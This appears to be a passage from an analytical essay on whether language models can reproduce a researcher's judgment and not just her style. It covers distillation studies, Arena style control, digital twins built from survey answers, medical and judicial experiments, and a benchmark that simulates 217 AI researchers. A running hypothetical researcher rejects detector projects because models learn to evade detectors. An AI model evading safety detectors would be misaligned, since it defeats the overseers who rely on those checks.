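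Hu and colleagues also found that R1 writes longer reasoning for problems that take people longer, with an average correlation of 0.64. For the models trained on R1's reasoning, the correlation was only 0.34, down from 0.53 before that training. These models seemed to write about 2.4 times as much as before, whether a problem was hard or not. Hu and colleagues conclude that they mimicked only the length of R1's reasoning, which is too strong, since they also got more answers right. The before-and-after comparison is also a little uneven, because it counts only the reasoning after training but the whole answer before it. Still, deciding how much work a problem deserves is part of a researcher's judgment, and the models apparently didn't learn it from examples of R1 doing it well.

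Small models can improve without training on correct solutions. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a small model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems. They trained one set of models on the 22,222 solutions that reached the right answer and another on the 25,778 that didn't. In mathematics, the second set was 97.7 percent as accurate as the first. On general knowledge, science and programming, one model averaged 23.7 percent before training, 34.7 percent after training on the correct solutions and 34.5 percent after training on the wrong ones. A solution with a wrong answer may be sound in most of its steps, but the models evidently learned something other than the answers. The models improved even when trained only on problems they could already solve at least seven times out of eight.

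Writing out intermediate steps is a visible feature of style, like ChatGPT's lists, but it also helps the model, which can use each written result in the next step. An authoritative tone doesn't help in this way. So copying how someone writes can make a model more capable if the writing includes the intermediate steps, but research posts seldom include them.

### Skills transfer more easily than facts

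In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) tested skill and knowledge separately. The knowledge was tables of random digits, whose entries a model could know only by having learned them. The skill was combining several look-ups in a branching order. They used on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answer and a teacher model supplies its probabilities for each next word. Students of a teacher that had the skill solved 79 percent of problems with a structure they had never seen, compared with less than 1 percent for a control group. Students of a teacher that knew extra facts recalled 13 percent of them.

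The cause lay largely in how the training measured the gap between student and teacher. If S(w) and T(w) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to word w, the two common measures are:

reverse KL = Σ S(w) log(S(w)/T(w))

forward KL = Σ T(w) log(T(w)/S(w))

Suppose the teacher gives the correct word a probability of 0.9 and the student, which doesn't know the fact, gives it 0.01. With natural logarithms, that word contributes about −0.05 to the reverse KL divergence and 4.05 to the forward KL divergence. Reverse KL, the usual choice in this method, therefore puts hardly any direct pressure on the student to learn the missing word. When Tang and Yang switched to forward KL, recall of the invented facts rose from 11 to 54 percent in one model and from 33 to 94 percent in another.

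They then tried the usual method on real material with a single model. On 809 questions about events of 2026, the student's score fell from 11.3 to 9.6 percent, while its teacher scored 84.6 percent. On 201 competition mathematics problems, a student with a different teacher improved from 17.4 to 23.9 percent, a modest gain of 13 problems. That teacher solved 43.8 percent. They didn't test forward KL on the real questions.

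Forward KL may not be enough outside the laboratory. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) added a teacher late in a small model's training, after it had read 4 trillion tokens. Compared with ordinary training on the same text, this improved reasoning but slowed the learning of facts, whichever measure they used. By that stage the student had learned 67 percent of the facts in the fifth that the teacher was surest about, but only 5 percent in the fifth it was least sure about, so most of the facts left to learn were ones the teacher couldn't teach well. Tang and Yang's teachers had studied the facts being taught, which probably explains the difference. He, Yen and colleagues got a better balance by using the teacher only where it was confident and the actual next word of the text elsewhere. This produced reasoning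 scores 1.6 to 1.7 times those from ordinary training, with about 97 percent of the factual recall.

How well a model can simulate a researcher depends a lot on whether judgment is more like a skill or a store of facts. Vogt's distrust of detectors comes partly from how she thinks about incentives, which a copy might pick up from her other arguments. It also comes from what happened in particular projects she stopped, and a copy can't work that out from her reasoning alone.

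### Taking style out of human votes

The 2023 raters had a successor on a much larger scale. On the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the votes produce a ranking. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tried to remove the effect of presentation from it. The ordinary ranking gives each model a strength β and estimates the chance that model A beats model B from the difference in strengths. Style control adds a term for the visible differences between the two answers:

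P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here z measures differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases, and γ is the weight voters seem to give each. The length difference is divided by the combined length, so a difference between 500 and 520 words counts for very little and one between 20 and 40 counts for a lot. The weight was 0.249 for length and between 0.019 and 0.031 for the three kinds of formatting. At 0.249, one unit on the adjusted length scale turns an even contest into about 56 to 44.

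After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. But the correction can also remove credit for real quality. LMSYS points out that a step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and better, and the formula doesn't distinguish that length from padding.

In April 2025 Meta released its model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score of 1417, which put it in second place. According to *If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying* (2026), the score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that developers couldn't get. The site's operators said Meta should have made clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They also released more than 2,000 contests, in which the entry gave long, heavily formatted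 answers with many emojis. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), style control moved the experimental version from second place to fifth. When the site later tested the standard version, it ranked 32nd. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained its models on test questions.

If style control had removed everything the customisation added, the experimental version should have ranked much closer to 32nd. The customised model may also have been better in substance, but it is at least as likely that voters liked something the formula didn't measure. The Decoder warns that score differences between neighbouring models are often marginal, so the rankings somewhat exaggerate the gap.

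The same month, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added tone and emojis to the formula. The experimental Llama and Grok-3 dropped in rank, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time before any correction. Emojis, the feature users had complained about most, had a weight of almost zero once the formula included tone and length. Very negative answers beat neutral ones slightly more than half the time, probably because some users had asked the model to insult them.

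Other rankings now make similar corrections, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load. All these rankings can correct only for the features their designers listed, and they estimate each feature's weight from votes on answers that also differ in content. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials, which could show voters the same content in different styles.

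## Agreeing with a person for different reasons

The 2023 exam revealed the weaknesses of the small copies of ChatGPT because its questions had right answers. There is no answer key for a person's judgment, so the usual test of a copy is to count how often it agrees with her. A copy can agree with her often just by giving the field's usual answers, because most experts agree with their field on most questions.

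Suppose Hanna Vogt answers 100 yes-or-no questions about AI safety, and sides with most of her colleagues on 85 of them and against them on 15. (These numbers are invented.) One model knows nothing about her and always gives the majority answer, so it agrees with her on 85 questions. A second model has learned something about how she thinks. It matches 90 percent of the answers she shares with the field and 60 percent of her dissents, which comes to

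0.9 × 85 + 0.6 × 15 = 76.5 + 9 = 85.5

The second model predicts nine of her dissents and the first predicts none, but their scores differ by only half a point. Even if both models answered the same questions, it would take about 27,000 questions to show that such a small difference wasn't luck.

The shared answers dominate the score. If d is the share of questions on which Vogt dissents, a is the model's rate of agreement on the other questions and b is its rate on the dissents, then

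agreement = (1 − d) × a + d × b

If Vogt dissents on 15% of questions (d = 0.15), a loss of ten points on the shared answers cancels a gain of about 57 points on the dissents. But people consult Vogt mainly for the dissents, since anyone in the field could have told them the rest. A later section discusses tests made up of questions on which Vogt dissents.

Even a model that matched all 100 answers could have reasons that Vogt would reject, like the simulated Vogt that turned down the detector project only because computing was expensive.

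### Correct diagnoses with faulty explanations

Medical questions have an answer key, so doctors can check how often a model reaches the right answer with a bad explanation. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that could read images, on 207 questions from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each question has a medical image and five possible answers. They prompted the model to describe the image, recall the relevant medical knowledge and then reason step by step to an answer. Nine doctors from different specialties answered the questions in their own fields, then checked the model's explanations against the journal's.

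The model answered 169 of the 207 questions correctly, or 81.6 percent. The doctors got 77.8 percent from memory, which is not significantly lower, and 95.2 percent when they could look things up. However, 35.5 percent of the model's correct answers came with a flawed explanation, so it gave a right answer with a sound explanation for only about 109 questions, or 53 percent. Most of the flaws were in its descriptions of the images. In one case it correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but didn't recognise that two skin lesions, shown from different angles, had the same cause.

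The 35.5 percent is a rough figure. Only one doctor checked each explanation, and when a second doctor rated the 34 internal medicine cases, the two agreed only moderately about the image descriptions. Doctors in the specialties with higher quiz scores also found more flaws, so the others may have missed some. Nobody rated the doctors' own explanations, so we can't tell whether the model's were worse.

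A model can often name the disease without reading the image properly, because the accompanying text contains enough clues. In *Capability of GPT-4V(ision) in the Japanese National Medical Licensing Examination*, GPT-4V answered 76 of 98 clinical questions correctly from the text alone, and adding the images didn't help. *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 With Vision in Neuroradiology Board-Style Exam Questions* reviews a later comparison of six models, including Claude 3.5, on 56 brain-imaging cases. The models' accuracy ranged from 62.5 to 76.8 percent with text and images together, and from 21.5 to 63.1 percent with images alone.

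Those models are also old, so these studies aren't a good guide to how often a current model gives a faulty explanation. But they show that a test of final answers can miss the fault entirely. A hospital that looked only at the quiz scores would have concluded that GPT-4V could read images about as well as its doctors.

### What moved the judges

Changing one feature of a case at a time can show what a decision depends on. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a slightly altered appeal from an international tribunal. They varied whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, which is legally irrelevant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants.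 Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy and never mentioned the defendant's character.

In Spamann and Klöhn's *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), the precedent strongly affected 91 students from elite US law schools and sympathy did not, while the reverse was true of 31 federal judges. The two groups also looked at the case documents in different patterns.

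Posner and Saran gave the same case to GPT-4o in *Judge AI* (2025). Like the students, the model followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character. Posner and Saran also tried to make it decide more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it explicitly to consider sympathy, according to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), which Claude drafted and they lightly edited. The model acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The summary concludes that this tendency is deeply embedded in the model's architecture. That conclusion is too strong, because the failure of several prompts doesn't show what would happen if someone fine-tuned a model on judges' actual votes.

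A test without this design could have missed the difference. Suppose a model decides only by precedent and a judge only by sympathy. They will agree when the precedent favours a sympathetic defendant or goes against an unsympathetic one, and disagree in the other two versions of the case. Anyone who tested them on just the first two versions would find perfect agreement.

In an April 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner suggested that the difference arises because models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, which leave out much of what really moves judges. The judges in the experiment left this out too when they wrote about the precedent but not the defendant. A simulated Vogt that learns from her posts has the same problem.

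GPT-4o failed as a copy of those judges, whether or not it was the better judge. One could argue that it was, since sympathy isn't supposed to matter. In another experiment Posner described, about which jurisdiction's law applies to a dispute, human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while the models applied the rules consistently and without error. Posner thinks such rigidity may be a weakness, and asked whether anyone would want law students as judges.

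The evidence about the judges themselves is mixed. Spamann (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, reports a similar experiment with 299 judges from seven countries. The effect of precedent was barely detectable, and its estimated size was smaller than that of irrelevant facts about the defendant. But Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no sign that sympathy mattered, and at best weak evidence that the law did. The evidence that precedent has little influence on judges in the laboratory is therefore stronger than the evidence that sympathy has a lot.

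### Digital twins built from survey answers

The judges and GPT-4o differed as groups. To test whether a model matches a particular person, researchers have built digital twins from people's survey answers and compared each twin's answers with the person's on other questions. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their background, personality, abilities and economic preferences. Answering them took each person almost two and a half hours over several weeks. In the last round, participants answered 88 of the questions again.

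The accuracy of a twin's answer depends on how far it is from the person's answer:

accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. For a yes-or-no question, it is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't.

People don't always agree with themselves. When the participants repeated the questions, their new answers matched their old ones with an average accuracy of 81.7 percent. Researchers therefore often divide the twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency:

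normalised accuracy = accuracy of the twin / accuracy of the person's own repeated answers

The twins in *Twin-2K-500* were 71.7 percent accurate, for a normalised accuracy of 71.7 / 81.7, or about 0.88. Joon Sung Park and colleagues reported similar results for 1,052 Americans, using transcripts of two-hour interviews. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) give Park's normalised accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as 0.83 with interviews and 0.86 with interviews and survey answers. Twins given only demographic facts scored 0.74.

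A normalised figure like 0.88 adjusts for people's inconsistency but not for how well a model can do without knowing the person, so it can make a twin sound nearly as good as asking the person again. To measure how well a model does without that knowledge, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the *Twin-2K-500* participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share an article, and compared full twins with versions that had less information.

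| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

A model given no information about the person scored 0.105 higher than random answers. Giving it more than 500 of the person's answers added another 0.014, and almost all of that gain came from the 14 demographic facts. If people were as consistent on these questions as they had been in the earlier survey, even random answers would have a normalised accuracy of about 0.77.

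### Why accuracy can be high and correlation low

Many people give similar answers, so a model that gives everyone the average answer can be quite accurate but provide no information about any one person. Correlation measures whether the people who score higher than others have twins that also score higher than other twins. It is 1 if the twins' answers rise exactly in line with the people's, and about 0 if the twins contain no information about how people differ from one another.

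Peng and colleagues give an example of two people with the same demographics who rate how little control they feel they have, on a scale from 1 to 7. One answers 2 and the other 4. Twins built from demographics both answer 3, so each is one point off. Twins built from full personal data might answer 3 and 5. They are equally accurate, since each is also one point off, but they correctly show which person feels less in control.

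Something close to this happened in the real data on that question. Full personal data raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907, but raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555. Peng and colleagues picked this question because the contrast was especially sharp. Across all the outcomes, the correlation rose much less, from 0.145 to 0.197. They compare 0.197 to the correlation between height and intelligence.

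A user who wants to know roughly what Vogt would say can rely on accuracy, but finding where she differs from her colleagues requires something like correlation, which was low.

The twins also tended toward the answers the model gives by default. Their answers varied less than people's did in 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a full twin's answers were 0.252 of the scale away from the person's, but only 0.175 away from those of the model given no information about the person, and 0.132 away from those of the twin given only demographics. By this measure, a twin was closer to a stereotype of people like its owner than to its owner. A simulated researcher would make the equivalent mistake if it answered as a typical member of the field, like the model that scored 85 in the example above.

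The choice of model seems to matter little. Most of the results come from GPT-4.1, but Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, and their highest correlation with any setup was 0.232. Kinzinger and Hartmann did much better with data from a long-running German household survey. Their most accurate twins reached 78.8 percent accuracy, and their highest correlation was 0.590. The difference is probably due to the questions. Kinzinger and Hartmann took their test questions from the same survey as the information in the prompt, and some facts about a person's work or household predict others well, whereas Peng and colleagues asked about new situations.

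The participants had also answered direct questions about themselves, which gave these twins an advantage that a simulated Vogt would lack. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, instead gave four models a person's Facebook posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as that person. Adding the posts did not consistently improve the models' answers, and longer excerpts did not reliably help. The models did best for people near the average. For people with very high or very low scores on a trait, their answers often stayed close to the middle, or were accurate at only one end of the scale. The study tested personality rather than judgment, and ten years of research posts would reveal more about their author's views than Facebook posts do. But the models' difficulty with unusual people is still relevant, because people consult a particular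 researcher for judgment that differs from the average.

### Richer data improved the content more than the style

Imitations can also reproduce a person's judgment but not their style, the reverse of the cases in earlier sections. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) compared twins that had detailed personal data with twins that had only demographics. The twins wrote about pandemic memories in English in one task and evaluated a scripted story in Chinese in another. Zhang and Ma measured how close the twins' texts were in meaning to what people had written, and separately compared features of the writing.

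In English, the detailed data brought the meaning of the texts closer to people's on all five measured dimensions with all four models, though a gap remained. In Chinese the results depended on the model, and one model's texts moved further away. The data did much less to make the writing style resemble people's. People mentioned more specific names, places and dates than any of the twins, and their texts varied more in length, while the twins used a wider range of words. Zhang and Ma conclude that richer data improves what a text conveys but not the individual style of the writing.

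This oversimplifies a little. With richer data, the grammatical patterns in the Chinese texts did move closer to people's in all four models, though the Chinese sample was small. The comparison also measures features of human writing in general more than individual habits, so a twin could fail it by sounding like a chatbot. Still, the result fits Schwitzgebel's opinion of the Dennett model. It also fits the study of one volunteer's messages, in which style came mainly from fine-tuning, since Zhang and Ma's twins used only prompts.

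A clumsy style is therefore weak evidence that an imitation's views are wrong. Vogt's colleagues might reject a simulation that sounded like a chatbot even if it predicted her decisions better than the one with the smoke alarms.

Zhang and Ma also found that the relevance of the data mattered more than its quantity. Selected information related to a personality trait predicted participants' answers nearly as well as everything they had supplied. If the same holds for researchers, a few of Vogt's detailed comments on rejected projects would be more useful than most of her posts.

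### When matching answers is enough

Many users arguably need only the answers. Kinzinger and Hartmann argue that a twin doesn't have to represent a person completely, only closely enough to be useful. A company that wants to know how many customers would buy a product can accept errors about individuals if those errors cancel out. But even the averages were only moderately good in the study by Peng and colleagues, who calculate that a group of twins estimated people's average answer about as well as a sample of ten real people would. That could still be enough for a first look at an idea.

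Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, explain why digital twins can match a group's average answer without being good twins of its members. Shuffling the twins' answers among people would leave the average and the spread unchanged but remove all information about individuals. Conversely, twins that all answer two points too high may still rank people correctly, and a small sample of human answers is then enough to correct them.

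Matching an individual's answers can be enough too. If Vogt's colleagues want to prepare for what she will say in Thursday's meeting, they need only her likely verdicts on familiar topics. They will find out on Thursday whether they guessed right, so mistakes do little harm.

Good answers to old questions may come from memory, so they aren't enough to show that a model will answer new ones well. Peng and colleagues tested the default effect, people's tendency to stay with a preselected option. The twins showed the effect strongly in a classic version of the experiment, which the model had probably read about, but not in a new version. A test that used only famous experiments would have missed this difference. The next section describes a study that put questions on new topics to simulations of 217 AI researchers.

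Two people who agree for different reasons will stop agreeing when one of the reasons no longer applies. Zhang and Ma used survey data from the pandemic to test whether twins respond to changed conditions. For three of their models, prediction accuracy varied by no more than half a percentage point whether or not the prompt gave the date and described current events. The models usually recognised the information but seemed to give it little weight. The twins also lacked some ordinary human reactions. About 45 percent of people typically refuse a vaccine in a scenario where it carries its own risks, but across five models between 0.2 and 9.4 percent of the twins did.

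The reasons also matter when people act on them. Suppose the simulated Vogt advises against the six-month detector project because of its cost, and the group cuts the project to one month. That is a sensible response to the advice. The real Vogt would also advise against the six-month project, but her reason is that a model can learn to evade a detector in a month, so she would object to the shorter project too.

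A person's own explanations are also an imperfect standard. The judges who decided the war crimes appeal wrote about precedent, but a copy that matched their opinions word for word would have learned the wrong reason for their decisions. If Vogt says she rejects detector projects because models evade detectors, a colleague could test that explanation by asking whether she would approve a project in which evasion is impossible.

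## 217 AI researchers simulated on topics new to them

The benchmark that Gu and colleagues published in March 2026 is probably the most direct test so far of whether a model can reproduce a researcher's judgment. Language models read a problem from a real paper and proposed how its author would tackle it. They could also read the author's earlier papers, but none of these covered the topic, so repeating past research would not be enough. Reading the earlier papers helped the models very little, and human raters thought almost none of the proposals carried over the author's way of thinking.

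### How the benchmark works

Gu and colleagues collected 3,422 papers by 217 AI researchers, about 16 each. They used only first-author papers because the first author usually does most of the work in this field. For 100 prominent researchers, ten senior doctoral students read the papers and extracted the material by hand. For the other 117, software and GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, did the extraction. The main results come only from the 100 prominent researchers.

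The students copied four kinds of passage from each paper's introduction:

- the background, which describes the problem;
- the motivation, which explains what is missing and why it matters;
- the approach, which gives the general idea;
- the solution, which describes what the authors did.

They then grouped each researcher's papers by topic and kept only researchers who had at least two topics with three papers each. The topic with the latest average date became the test, and the earlier topics became the researcher's history. The gap between the two was most often about two years. This split makes it possible to look for habits of thought that survive a change of subject, much as Mosteller and Wallace looked for words whose use doesn't depend on the subject.

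For each test paper, the model read the real background passage and wrote an approach and a solution. The test therefore leaves out the choice of problem, one of the most important parts of research judgment. In one example, the background ends with the statement that nobody yet knows how well language models can teach other agents to solve reasoning tasks, which reveals what the paper is about.

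### Five conditions and five judgment scores

Gu and colleagues ran the test under five conditions, which differed in what the model read besides the background. With no history, the model had to rely on its general abilities. Another researcher's papers served as a control, since a model that did equally well with them would not be learning anything about the person. The main test used the researcher's own papers on earlier topics. Other papers on the same topic as the test paper showed how much the change of subject mattered. The last condition supplied the researcher's actual motivation for the test paper, including its core idea, to show how well a model could do when given the researcher's goal.

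GPT-5-nano scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on five kinds of consistency with the researcher:

- foundational premise, the way the researcher frames problems (someone may repeatedly trace them to noise in the data);
- strategic preference, the choices made in trade-offs (someone may prefer a general theory to a practical application);
- logic mapping, the pattern of reasoning (someone may turn to symbolic formalism whenever a problem gets complex);
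- keyword style, the preferred vocabulary (someone may write "feature manifold" where others write "embedding space");
- taboo avoidance, which means staying away from approaches the researcher has criticised (a critic of brute-force data fitting should not propose collecting more data and training on it).

The table gives the scores for foundational premise. Qwen-3 and Llama 3.1 are small open models with 8 billion parameters.

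| What the model read besides the background | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 | Qwen-3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.16 | 3.81 | 3.51 | 3.03 |
| Another researcher's papers | 4.08 | 3.54 | 3.28 | 2.74 |
| The researcher's papers on earlier topics | 4.26 | 3.78 | 3.51 | 3.02 |
| The researcher's papers on the same topic | 4.51 | 4.10 | 4.07 | 3.55 |
| The researcher's actual motivation | 4.64 | 4.27 | 4.29 | 3.77 |

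### What the researcher's own papers added

Gu and colleagues conclude that models can imitate a researcher's behaviour, because every model did better with the researcher's own papers than with a stranger's. But much of this difference arose because the stranger's papers made the models do worse. These papers lowered the premise score of all 19 models, probably by distracting them with irrelevant methods. Compared with no history, the researcher's earlier papers raised the premise score for eight models, lowered it for nine and left it unchanged for two. GPT-5.1's premise score rose by 0.10, about a fifth of what it gained from reading the actual motivation. Averaged over the five scores, its gain from the earlier papers was about 0.05.

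Taboo avoidance was the only score that rose for all 19 models when they were given the researcher's earlier papers. Introductions often criticise other methods, so two of them may be enough to show a model what to avoid.

The gains may be small partly because the models read so little. In each condition with past papers, a search program supplied only two of them, in the form of the four extracted passages. The results show what current models do with a little evidence about a person, and a model that had read every paper in full might do better.

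One of Qwen-3's proposals shows what often went wrong. In the real paper, a teacher model predicted how a weaker student model would answer with and without help, so that it could save its explanations for the questions where they would help most. Qwen-3 was given two of the researcher's earlier papers, one about sentences with "and" and "or" and one about grading short answers. It proposed to teach other agents by combining the dataset from one paper with the features from the other. Its example of a helpful explanation only repeated the invented student's answer, that a car didn't start because it had too little fuel.

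For a 2014 paper on detecting sentiment in tweets, GPT-5.1 proposed using hashtags and emojis as free labels for a tweet's mood. This built on the researcher's earlier work, which had treated the web as a source of free training data. The real paper described a competition for which the organisers had extended a shared collection of tweets and added sarcastic ones. The proposal doesn't match the paper, but it is a plausible guess at what the researcher might have tried if he had been building a system. Nothing in the background passage indicated that he was organising a competition.

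The higher scores with same-topic papers are also hard to interpret, because those papers contain some of the answer. The 2014 competition continued one from 2013, so a paper about the earlier round would have described most of the solution. Gu and colleagues excluded only the test paper itself from this condition, which apparently left in any papers the author wrote on the topic later. They think the higher scores show that models can't extract what stays the same in a researcher's thinking when the subject changes, but access to part of the answer may also have raised the scores.

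*DeepConnect* (2026) describes a tool that already uses this kind of simulation to help people find collaborators in other fields. It gives GPT-5.1 a researcher's name, fields and paper abstracts so that a user can rehearse a conversation with the researcher before contacting them. The designers instruct the model to rely only on the publications and to say when a topic falls outside them. This precaution is sensible, but a user from another field mostly wants to know how the researcher would react to an idea that isn't in the publications.

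### What the human raters thought

Three senior doctoral students also rated proposals by GPT-5.1 and by a much larger version of Qwen-3, using one paper from each of the 100 researchers. They put each proposal in one of four categories.

| Category | GPT-5.1, earlier topics | GPT-5.1, same topic | Large Qwen-3, earlier topics | Large Qwen-3, same topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relation to the researcher's thinking | 9% | 3% | 11% | 3% |
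| Simple imitation of past work | 51% | 26% | 58% | 35% |
| Attempted to transfer the thinking, but failed | 38% | 67% | 31% | 60% |
| Successful transfer | 2% | 4% | 0% | 1% |

These ratings are hard to reconcile with the scores from GPT-5-nano. Its instructions define a 4 as a proposal that captures the core of the researcher's thinking and a 3 as one that any researcher in the field could have written. GPT-5.1's proposals based on earlier topics averaged between 3.84 and 4.45 on the five scores, but the human raters found no successful transfer in 98 percent of them. GPT-5.1 also averaged 4.16 for premises when it had no information about the researcher, although such proposals should score near 3.

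Several things could explain these generous scores. The background passage contains some of the researcher's framing, so a proposal that follows it closely will seem to share the researcher's premises. GPT-5.1 may have seen the papers in training, as one of them dates from 2014. GPT-5-nano may have rated proposals highly for being fluent and detailed, and it may have favoured GPT-5.1's writing because OpenAI made both models. The differences between conditions are more informative than the scores themselves.

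The human ratings have problems too. The raters' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.43, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If this figure covers all four sets of proposals, two raters chose the same category about 67 percent of the time, compared with about 43 percent by chance. Distinguishing imitation from a failed attempt at something deeper is especially difficult because raters must guess what the model was trying to do.

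The raters also didn't judge the researchers' own solutions. A well-known researcher's work on a new topic may look nothing like their earlier work, so raters who saw the real solutions without knowing what they were might have counted only some of them as successful transfers. The 2 percent should be compared with that share. The 2 percent is also uncertain. If it means two successes in 100 independent cases, the true rate could be from about 0.2 to 7 percent.

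### Word overlap rose while judgment scores fell

Gu and colleagues also fine-tuned the two small models. In one version, they trained a separate copy on each researcher's earlier papers. In the other, they trained a single model on all the researchers' papers and started each example with a profile of the researcher, so that the model could learn to write differently for different people. The table shows the results for Qwen-3 when it read no past papers during the test.

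| Measure | Before training | One model per researcher | One model for all researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the real text | 23.08 | 23.40 | 27.16 |
| Foundational premise | 3.51 | 3.50 | 2.71 |
| Strategic preference | 3.66 | 3.71 | 2.89 |
| Logic mapping | 3.44 | 3.49 | 2.59 |
| Keyword style | 3.36 | 3.37 | 2.82 |
| Taboo avoidance | 3.62 | 3.69 | 3.34 |

Training on one researcher's papers changed almost nothing, perhaps because so few papers were available. Joint training raised word overlap by about four points but lowered all five judgment scores, so the model with the highest word overlap had the worst judgment scores. Llama 3.1 followed the same pattern, except that its taboo score rose. Its word overlap rose from 22.12 to 28.04, and its premise score fell from 3.03 to 2.81.

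Gu and colleagues explain that training on many people at once averages out what is distinctive about each. The fall in the keyword style score supports this, because the score should have risen if the model had learned how each researcher writes. The model seems to have learned how AI papers in general are written, so the experiment doesn't show a model gaining a person's style while losing the person's judgment.

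The rise in word overlap may not even reflect a better match. The measure, ROUGE-1, counts the words that two texts share, and in its common form it is

ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words / (words in proposal + words in real text)

Suppose a 400-word proposal shares 70 words with a real text of 200 words. Its word-overlap score is 140/600, or 23.3 percent. If the model cuts the proposal to 320 words and keeps all 70, the score rises to 140/520, or 26.9 percent. A model trained on real introductions would probably learn to write at their length, and that alone could account for a four-point rise. Length probably also explains why GPT-5.1, which wrote very long proposals, had both the lowest word overlap of all 19 models (9.52) and the highest premise score.

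Alternatively, joint training may have made the small models worse at proposing research of any kind. GPT-5-nano separately rated how closely each proposal resembled the real paper in substance, and Qwen-3's rating fell from 3.41 to 2.99.

### Can these scores separate judgment from style?

One of the five judgment scores, keyword style, measures style and could easily be left out, but the other four may depend on style too. Gu and colleagues told the model that wrote the profiles for joint training to act as an expert in stylometry and extract the author's "stylistic fingerprint". The fingerprint's five parts were premise, strategy, logic, keywords and taboos, the same five qualities that the benchmark scores as consistency of thought.

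Across the 19 models with no history, the average premise and keyword scores also have a correlation of about 0.95 (calculated from the published results). These models had no information about the individual researchers, so the scores probably reflect general quality to a large extent. The judge, GPT-5-nano, may be giving high marks on everything to proposals that seem expert. Correlations between averages can hide differences between individual proposals, but if the judge could distinguish vocabulary from premises, the two scores would probably diverge more often.

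The same doubt applies to the most successful prompting method. A model first drafts a proposal using a personality profile of the researcher, then searches the researcher's past work for relevant details and adds them. Finally, it rewrites the proposal to fit a profile with the same five headings the judge uses, replacing general terms with the researcher's usual ones and removing anything the researcher avoids. This raised Qwen-3's premise score from 3.51 to 4.01, almost as high as when it read the researcher's other papers on the same topic (4.07). Some of the gain may be real, since the method also brings in information from old papers. But the last step fits a finished proposal to the judge's headings, and Gu and colleagues think prompting changed how the reasoning was expressed more than the reasoning itself.

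One defense of the scores is that vocabulary often reflects how a researcher thinks. Someone who writes "manifold" may think about data geometrically and choose methods accordingly. But a judge that reads only the proposal can't easily tell whether the word reflects the method or is only there for style. Researchers could check by having a model rewrite every proposal in the same neutral prose before scoring. If the differences between conditions disappeared, they had come mostly from the wording.

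The judge, GPT-5-nano, scored each proposal against a profile of the researcher. Gu and colleagues built this profile by having a model explain how the test paper's thinking was inherited from the earlier papers. This assumes that the thinking was inherited, and a model asked to find continuity would probably find some even if the researcher had changed approach with the new topic. The judge also saw the real solution, so a high score may partly mean that the proposal resembled that particular paper.

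*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows that such scores can depend on the judge and on vague wording. Li and colleagues tested forecasts about research communities rather than individuals, on 52 topics, by checking whether later papers matched a model's proposed ideas. With one method, at least one of five ideas from a small Qwen model matched a later paper in 94.9 percent of cases, compared with 75.6 percent for the stronger GPT-4.1. But the Qwen model's ideas were broader, and broad ideas match more papers. Li and colleagues couldn't determine how much of the advantage came from this. When a second model judged the same forecasts, the scores of a forecasting system they had trained themselves changed substantially. Gu and colleagues used one judge and didn't score how specific the proposals were, although a vague proposal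 should fit almost any researcher's profile.

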